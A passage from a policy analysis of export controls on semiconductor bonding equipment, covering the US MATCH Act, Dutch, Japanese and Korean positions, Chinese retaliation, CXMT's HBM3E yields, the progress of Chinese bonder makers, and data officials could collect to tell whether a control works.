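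An allied control would not automatically put a bonder on the list. It might have done so under the April version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which included any chipmaking tool that already needed an allied licence for China under a presumption of denial. The June amendment omits that provision.

The act would more likely reach bonders through its limits on who can buy them. The controls on key plants cover every "applicable item", which includes foreign goods with any controlled U.S. content and goods containing chips that were presumably made using U.S. technology. Almost every modern bonder fits that definition, even one classified as EAR99. If the Netherlands were on the list of countries without equivalent controls, the fallback would prohibit Besi from shipping a hybrid bonder from there to a key plant, a sale that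 needs no U.S. licence today.

CXMT's plants would probably count as key plants. CXMT is not on the Entity List, but the existing end-use control restricts supplies for advanced DRAM, and the definition also covers any Chinese plant that produces advanced chips. A company that only packages chips for others might not count, because neither the definition nor section 744.23 settles whether stacking memory amounts to producing it. A memory maker might therefore still be able to have its stacking done by a packaging company with unrestricted bonders.

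The bill's definition of an allied supplier country leaves another gap. It covers only countries that produce key equipment, which includes components. A country that made bonders but nothing on the key list would not meet the definition, so the fallback would not apply to its exports. The Netherlands and Japan clearly qualify. Whether Austria or Malaysia qualifies would depend on what else its factories make, and Besi builds most of its machines in Malaysia.

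The bill could also trigger U.S. controls even where an allied government wanted to comply. None of the five main supplier governments has a general power to restrict everything a civilian chipmaker buys. The bill accepts other controls with "the same practical effect", so a government could list individual machines and refuse licences for the key plants. But to match a rule that covers almost any item, it would have to list a very wide range of goods. Unless the agencies interpreted the phrase generously, several allies would probably miss the deadline, and U.S. controls on bonders for those plants would follow even though no government had singled out bonders.

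### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. A Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, has sponsors from both parties, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and negotiators released an agreed text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026).

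The agreed text includes the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days, and that the chip measures had gained momentum after revelations about the chief executive of Nvidia and a former executive of a company that bought its chips. As of 9 December the act was not yet law. Negotiators may have changed the June terms, so a bonder maker would need to check the deadline, the list of key equipment and the definition of a key plant in the final text.

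### Who should decide, and who pays

The Dutch government objects mainly to the reach of the US bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the government had called the effect on ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. Later that month, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the bill went too far and would put Europe at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against it.

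Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, ABC News reported. French President Emmanuel Macron has offered support, saying that Europe should show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

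Supporters reply that unequal rules are already unfair to the companies that face the strictest ones. Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor, said the bill would "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. The argument is reasonable for etching and deposition tools, where American companies compete with Japanese ones under different restrictions. It is weaker for bonders, because the United States has no major bonder maker to protect from foreign competition, so the case for controlling them has to rest on security.

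Jetten's point about existing rules is also weaker for bonders than for lithography. The Netherlands already restricts many lithography machines but has no reported control on bonders, so existing agreements do not cover HBM stacking. That gap justifies asking the Dutch government to control bonder exports, but it leaves open which government should decide on each sale.

For equipment makers, the main cost is lost revenue. ASML earned about 30% of its 2025 revenue in China, according to Tom's Hardware, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Morningstar's lower estimate equals 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 sales, but Morningstar said the company could redirect most of those sales to other customers. Besi may be able to do the same while orders for AI packaging equipment remain strong. A smaller maker that depends on a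 few Chinese customers would find it harder.

Makers can also argue that a control creates customers for their Chinese competitors. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects China to remain unable to make its own advanced chips for years without foreign tools, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). That may hold for lithography, but it is less safe to assume for bonders, since South Korea's Hanwha won its first order from SK hynix about five years after it started developing TC bonders.

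### What Japan and South Korea stand to lose

Japanese and South Korean officials have been less outspoken than the Dutch about the MATCH Act, but their earlier positions show what they are likely to want. When Japan announced its 2023 controls, its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said they were not aimed at any particular country. A country-neutral entry for bonders would suit that policy better than a list of Chinese buyers. Such an entry would satisfy the act only if Japan also presumed denial for the key plants, but Japan did not plan to refuse most applications under its 2023 controls.

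South Korea has to consider its memory makers as well as its bonder makers. Samsung and SK hynix both run plants in China and rely on a steady supply of foreign tools. In August 2025 BIS announced it would end their standing permission to bring in U.S. equipment, and South Korea's trade ministry said it had stressed to the Commerce Department how important stable operations were. The United States later approved shipments for 2026 under an annual licence. The episode gave Seoul a reason to be wary of arrangements that U.S. officials can change at short notice.

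The June amendment addresses part of that concern by exempting existing foreign-owned plants, but the exemption would not help Hanmi or Hanwha if they lost sales to CXMT. Samsung and SK hynix, however, compete with CXMT and would benefit if it had more trouble making HBM. South Korea's interests are therefore divided, which makes it a better candidate for a negotiated control than its large share of the bonder market might suggest.

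### Retaliation

China has threatened consequences but has not said exactly what they would be. After the April committee vote, its commerce ministry warned that the legislation would "severely disrupt" global chip supply chains (The Next Web, *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*). Beijing repeated the criticism in July when lawmakers moved to add the measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

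The threat is credible because China has restricted exports before. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its new controls, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers ran short of parts.

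For bonders, retaliation could easily cost more than the lost sales. If China imposed losses of $20 million on each country in the two-supplier example, a joint control would be worthwhile only above $2 million per machine, twice the earlier figure. If China punished only the first government to act, each government would have another reason to wait for the other.

If allied governments imposed their controls on the same day, China would have no obvious first target for retaliation. They could also agree in advance to share scarce materials or help an affected industry, which would be a practical form of the solidarity Macron has called for. Neither step would remove the risk, because China could still single out the country with the most to lose. Governments that already expect retaliation over lithography might do better to include bonders in the same package than to provoke a second dispute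 later.

### Talks between the United States and China

Allies also have to consider whether the United States will keep its own controls. In late 2025, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. The United States suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. BIS has since extended the U.S. suspension and, for months after the truce, added no companies to the Entity List.

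A Dutch or Korean minister could reasonably worry that restricting bonder exports at Washington's request would bring retaliation from China, and that the United States would then trade away its own measures. The ally would then be the restrained supplier in the example. The truce also shows that retaliation can work, since China obtained the suspension after threatening rare earth supplies.

The MATCH Act would give allies some assurance that US controls will last, because its deadlines would be law and officials could not suspend them as easily as they suspended the rule on subsidiaries. But the agencies would still decide whether to add bonders to the Act's key equipment. An ally that wanted firmer assurance could make its own control depend on the United States keeping an equivalent restriction, with a right to withdraw if Washington relaxed it in a deal with Beijing.

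## How to tell whether controls on bonders are working

None of the five main supplier governments appears to have put a bonder on its export control list, so nobody can yet compare sales before and after a control. But officials can record a baseline now, which would help them judge later whether a control is working and help allies decide whether to stay in a joint one. Several recent episodes show how easily officials could misread the evidence.

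### Five signs to watch

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data | a sudden rise or fall in imports | which plant received the machines, or usually which type they were |
| Makers' revenue from China | how much a maker depends on Chinese buyers | whether those buyers stack HBM or package phone chips |
| Orders before a rule takes effect | possible stockpiling, months before delivery | whether the buyer simply has a new plant to equip |
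| Chinese HBM output and yield | how much memory Chinese AI chipmakers can get | which production step causes the losses |
| Factory tests of Chinese bonders | how close a domestic replacement is | whether a control caused its development |

Customs heading 8486 covers both lithography machines and bonders, and nobody appears to have published an import series for bonders alone. The recorded origin could also mislead, because Besi is a Dutch company but makes most of its machines in Malaysia. Customs data is more useful for tracking when purchases happen, and it showed the buying rush before the Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023.

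Toolmakers' revenue is hard to interpret too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which uses data up to 2024, found that the largest foreign makers of chipmaking equipment kept increasing their sales to China as controls tightened. CSIS thinks Chinese plants were probably buying early because they expected stricter rules, so the increase may not mean that the controls failed. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese buyers would probably cut back while they absorbed their earlier purchases.

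Stockpiling can make a control look like a failure at first and a success later. For example, a memory maker that needs 10 TC bonders a year might buy 20 while a rule is pending and none the year after. Its imports double and then fall to zero, but after two years it owns as many machines as it would have without the rule. Officials should therefore look at both years together. A stockpile becomes less useful over time, since a bonder bought for 8-layer stacks may not be accurate enough for 16-layer ones.

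Orders give the earliest warning of stockpiling, because advanced bonders take months to deliver. But a surge in orders can have ordinary causes. According to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion). The plant would need many bonders even if no control were coming. Stockpiling is a more likely explanation if a buyer orders more machines than its cleanrooms can hold, or unusually large quantities of spare parts.

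### Did Hanmi stop selling to China?

On 13 May 2025, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed a report from the trade publication EE Times China that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping them TC bonders. The news of rising Chinese orders for TC bonders had come out less than three weeks earlier.

TrendForce treated the halt as a rumour. Hanmi does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied it, and no shipping data has shown whether it happened.

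No known South Korean or U.S. rule required Hanmi to stop. It might have been responding to private pressure or preparing for a new rule, since there were rumours that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese HBM. It also had a commercial reason to put Chinese buyers last, because Micron had just ordered about 50 of its bonders, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025).

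Hanmi's sales figures do not help much. Overseas customers accounted for as much as 90% of its sales in the first quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders"... Korean Memory HBM Leadership Under Threat*, but that figure combines sales to Micron with any sales to Chinese buyers.

Hanmi was also an official sponsor of the Shanghai trade fair where it showed new bonders in March 2026, and one of them, the Wide TC Bonder, is for making HBM, as Asiae reported. Hanmi would be unlikely to sponsor the fair if it had abandoned the Chinese market, but it could have stopped supplying memory makers there while still seeking orders from packaging companies.

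EE Times China expected a halt in Hanmi's bonder shipments to slow the growth of China's HBM capacity sharply and raise wafer costs by nearly 30%. But 18 months later, CXMT was reportedly mass-producing a much newer generation of HBM. CXMT may already have had enough bonders, found another supplier or continued to receive Hanmi's machines. Officials should not use the episode as evidence for or against a bonder control until they know which of these happened.

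### CXMT's progress to December 2026

CXMT reportedly began mass production of HBM2 in late 2024, two years ahead of schedule. In spring 2025 TrendForce relayed reports that Chinese memory makers were aiming for HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027. Liang and Li, in *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap*, gave the same year for CXMT's HBM3E. The company appears to have beaten that target slightly:

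- **August 2026:** CXMT began risk production of HBM3E, meaning early manufacturing before the process is fully proven, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).
- **September:** the chip designers T-Head, which belongs to Alibaba, and Cambricon were testing CXMT's memory, according to a report in The Information that 장 cites.
- **28 October:** Reuters reported that CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, summarises the report.
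- **November:** mass production began, according to a Morgan Stanley note of 5 December.

Estimates of CXMT's yield vary widely. Reuters' sources put it at 20–30% in October. Morgan Stanley estimated about 40% in December, but two days earlier Nomura had estimated about 25% after final testing. The two banks may have measured yield at different stages. SK hynix achieves about 70%, but it and Samsung reportedly managed only 10–20% when they started making HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT's early yield is not unusually low. Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027.

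CXMT's HBM3E may be less advanced than its name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said it performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and another meant to improve yields.

Production can be worthwhile even at a low yield. If CXMT and SK hynix spent the same amount on each stack they started, CXMT at a 25% yield would spend 2.8 times as much per working stack as SK hynix at 70%. But Reuters' sources say Chinese companies already pay several times the normal price for advanced HBM through unofficial channels, so CXMT could still find buyers. Analysts therefore need to know how many stacks CXMT ships as well as its yield, and neither bank's reported estimate includes shipments.

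The timing of XMC's progress is less clear. The December 2024 reports of its growing HBM efforts indicate its intentions, but they do not show whether it has reached volume production or what yield it achieves.

### Which step holds CXMT back

HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian site, breaks down CXMT's yield by stage. Its wording is unclear, but the figures are consistent if 30% of the memory chips survive fabrication and 70% of the stacks survive assembly. Together, those rates give an overall yield of 21%, close to the 20% the site reports.

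On these numbers, memory fabrication is a much tighter limit than bonding. Halving CXMT's assembly losses would raise its overall yield from 21% to only 25.5%, while halving its fabrication losses would raise it to 45.5%. Morgan Stanley's 40% estimate would be impossible with a fabrication yield of 30%, so either CXMT has improved quickly or the two sources measured different things.

Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, also regards memory fabrication as the greater long-term obstacle. In 2025 CXMT's best memory process was three generations behind the leaders' and good enough for HBM up to HBM3, which fits the test results for CXMT's HBM3E. Zakaria expects CXMT to manage about two more process generations with older lithography machines, but to struggle after that without extreme ultraviolet lithography, which export controls deny to China. Making a fast enough base chip will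 also become harder from HBM4 on.

TSV etching seems to be the least serious of the three limits. HBM needs holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide, and AMEC advertises an etcher that can make them as narrow as 1 micrometre. However, the advertised figure doesn't show how reliably the etcher works in volume production. Plants etch TSVs during wafer processing, so defective TSVs could account for some of CXMT's fabrication losses.

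Zakaria expected bonding to slow CXMT for a time, but not because of export controls. CXMT was reportedly adopting mass reflow and would need time to control warpage and find a suitable moulding compound. SK hynix developed its compound with Japan's Namics and has exclusive rights to it. CXMT may therefore need better materials and more practice as much as better bonders.

Bonding could limit output more as stacks get taller. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly has eight layers. If failed bonds caused all of its assembly losses, a 70% assembly yield would mean that 95.6% of bonds succeed. At that rate, only 59% of 12-layer stacks and 49% of 16-layer stacks would survive. The true success rate per bond is probably higher, since thinning and moulding also damage chips. Even so, a control on bonders would matter more for future products than for CXMT's present one.

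### How good Chinese bonders are

Chinese companies have made more visible progress with hybrid bonders than with the TC bonders that HBM makers use today. The table draws on *设备龙头北方华创4.05亿收购诺合键维，先进封装布局提速* (张, 2026), *北方华创拟4.05亿元收购诺合键维，加码混合键合设备布局* (金融界, 2026), *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (Yicai Global, 2026), and coverage by CFi.CN and TrendForce.

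| Maker | Type of bonder | Reported accuracy | Customers and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | hybrid, both chip-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer | no figure | customer validation complete; batch orders |
| Nuohe Jianwei | hybrid | "nanometre-level" | repeat orders, but no mass production yet |
| Piotech | hybrid | no figure | repeat orders for a volume-production model |
| Maxwell | hybrid | no figure | delivered; customers still validating |
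| Baiao Chemical | hybrid | no figure | delivered; customers still validating |
| Qinghe Jingyuan | hybrid, both chip-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer | ±50 nanometres | reportedly in volume production |
| PrecisioNext | TC | no figure | unproven in mass production in May 2025 |

Qinghe Jingyuan's figure is hard to compare with the 0.1 micrometres that Besi gives for its hybrid bonder. It appears twice as good, but it covers both chip-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer machines and comes without a speed or a number of standard deviations. The claim of volume production also fits poorly with an analyst's view, in the same CFi.CN item, that Chinese hybrid bonders have yet to move from validation to batch supply. Nuohe Jianwei's claim of "nanometre-level" accuracy is too vague to compare.

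Repeat orders are better evidence than published accuracy figures, because they come from customers who have already tried the machine. But the coverage doesn't give the number of machines or the products they make. By comparison, Besi had orders for more than 150 hybrid bonders by the end of 2025. Accounts of Naura's progress also differ, with 张 reporting batch orders, while 박 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, says only that the chip-to-wafer machine had reached the stage of customer use.

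The only TC bonder in the table is also a poor match for CXMT. According to EE Times China, PrecisioNext's Loong series supported only a limited range of processes, such as the film method, while CXMT was reportedly moving to mass reflow. This information is more than a year old, and PrecisioNext may have improved the machine since. If it has not, Chinese memory makers would find it harder to replace foreign TC bonders than the recent news about hybrid bonding suggests.

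Chinese toolmakers are also developing the equipment that prepares chips for bonding. 박 reports that Hwatsing has supplied polishing machines to a major Chinese memory maker's HBM lines, and that AMEC's plasma dicing machine has reached validation with important customers. A control on this equipment would therefore face growing Chinese competition too.

### The 2026 acquisitions and Huawei's stacking plan

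On 15 October 2026 Naura, China's largest chip-equipment maker, agreed to buy Nuohe Jianwei for 405 million yuan ($60.5 million). Nuohe Jianwei was founded only in April 2025, but it acquired its hybrid-bonding technology, business and research team from elsewhere, so its short history does not show how quickly a newcomer can develop a bonder.

The price is weak evidence of the technology's value, because Naura's chairman sits on the investment committee of the fund selling the company. Nuohe Jianwei lost 9.4 million yuan in the first half of 2026, which Naura attributed to low revenue and heavy research spending while the bonder was still in development and validation.

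A week later, CFi.CN reported that AMEC would invest up to 35 million yuan in Qinghe Jingyuan and raise its stake to 7.07%. AMEC wants to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment used in advanced packaging within five years, through acquisitions and its own research.

Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, links this interest to the limits on China's access to tools for making smaller transistors. Stacking chips and connecting them more densely is one of the few other ways to narrow the performance gap. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI processors, calls its version of this approach the "Tau scaling law".

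If Huawei's plan works, hybrid bonders could matter for Chinese processors well before HBM makers need them. Each stacked processor would still need working chips, enough memory and a way to carry away heat. To judge whether the plan has worked, officials should look for a Huawei processor on sale with hybrid-bonded chips, then compare its performance, power use and production volume with those of an unstacked design.

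### Delay or substitution?

Supporters of export controls argue that they delay China's AI chips, while critics argue that they mainly speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Both can happen at once. A control might set a memory maker back two years and also bring a Chinese bonder to market a year sooner.

There is good evidence that a shortage of memory is holding back Chinese AI chips. Reuters' sources said chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. U.S. controls on HBM probably contributed, because they block the normal route for buying it. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also points to limits on imports of critical equipment. But none of this can result from a general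 control on bonders, because no such control exists.

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly at the same time. Domestic machines made up 35% of those installed in Chinese chip plants in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to figures from the Chinese research firm Jiwei cited in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). They accounted for only 23% of that year's spending, partly because the most expensive tools still come from abroad. Revenue at 27 listed Chinese toolmakers rose 31% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *中 반도체 장비업계 상반기 순익 90% 이상 급증...기업별 실적은 희비* (2026).

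Controls are only one possible cause of that growth. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, also credits AI investment and new memory plants, and points to a worldwide shortage of equipment. China set the goal of replacing foreign chipmaking tools in its industrial plans of 2006 and 2015, long before the present controls. CSIS found no simple relationship between controls and Chinese progress. Some of the fastest progress came in industries without controls, such as solar cells, where the equipment was less complex.

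Chinese companies are developing bonders even though foreign machines are still widely available, which weakens the claim that a control would create Chinese competitors that would not otherwise exist. However, fear of future controls may already be encouraging these companies. In 2019, YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to replacing American technology, although no significant U.S. controls applied to it at the time. A formal control could still speed up the development of Chinese bonders by giving their makers more customers and more chances to test their machines in production.

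### Data that would separate the two

Published yield estimates are too imprecise to measure the effect of a bonder control. If a control forced CXMT to use worse machines and the success rate per bond fell from 99.5% to 98.5%, the bonding yield of a 12-layer stack would fall from 94.2% to 83.4%. With a fabrication yield of 30% and no other losses, the overall yield would fall from 28.3% to 25.0%. That drop is about 3 percentage points, while the Morgan Stanley and Nomura estimates differ by 15. The effect would be easier to see if CXMT could not get enough bonders at all, because it would then have finished memory chips that it could not stack.

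Better evidence would come from inside the supply chain:

- **Yield by stage.** If fabrication improves while assembly does not, bonding is probably becoming the tighter limit.
- **Bonders installed and in use.** A count by maker and model would separate stockpiled machines from working ones and show whether Chinese machines were replacing foreign ones.
- **HBM stacks shipped against earlier plans.** A shortfall would support the case for delay, provided that poor fabrication or weak demand did not cause it.
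- **Validation dates for Chinese bonders.** If customers began approving them much faster after a control, substitution would be the likelier effect.

Governments could also compare a controlled machine with an uncontrolled one. Suppose they restrict TC bonders but not flip-chip bonders. Over the next two years, Chinese makers' share of their home market rises from 5% to 25% for TC bonders and from 20% to 30% for flip-chip bonders. If both shares would otherwise have grown by 10 percentage points, the control accounts for the other 10 points of the rise in their TC bonder share. This comparison would be unreliable if buyers had stockpiled TC bonders or expected flip-chip bonders to be restricted next. Officials would also need figures from well before the announcement, so they should start collecting them before they propose a control.

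Licensing officers are well placed to gather some of this information by asking exporters to report where each machine was installed, when it entered production and whether the customer was also testing a Chinese alternative. Chinese buyers may refuse to share their yields, but bonder makers often learn about production problems during service visits. A complete ban on sales and servicing would cut off that source of information just when governments wanted to measure the ban's effect.

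### China's controls on its own bonding technology

China has also drafted a rule that would require a licence to export wafer-bonding technology for 3D NAND, the layered flash memory used in storage drives (Downing, *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*, 7 December 2026). The rule would also cover DRAM technology, but not finished chips or drives. It could disrupt reported deals under which Samsung and SK hynix would license patents from YMTC.

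Those deals suggest that the two Korean companies value Chinese bonding technology enough to pay for it. But YMTC relies on EV Group's wafer bonders, so a Chinese company can have valuable knowledge of a bonding process and still depend on foreign machines.

The draft gives China a possible response to a control on bonders, particularly one that South Korea joined. Its effect would depend on the final wording and on whether Samsung and SK hynix could develop their own methods without infringing YMTC's patents. A government that measured only the harm to Chinese memory makers would miss any harm to its own, so it should also track whether China delays or refuses licences for these deals after a bonder control begins.
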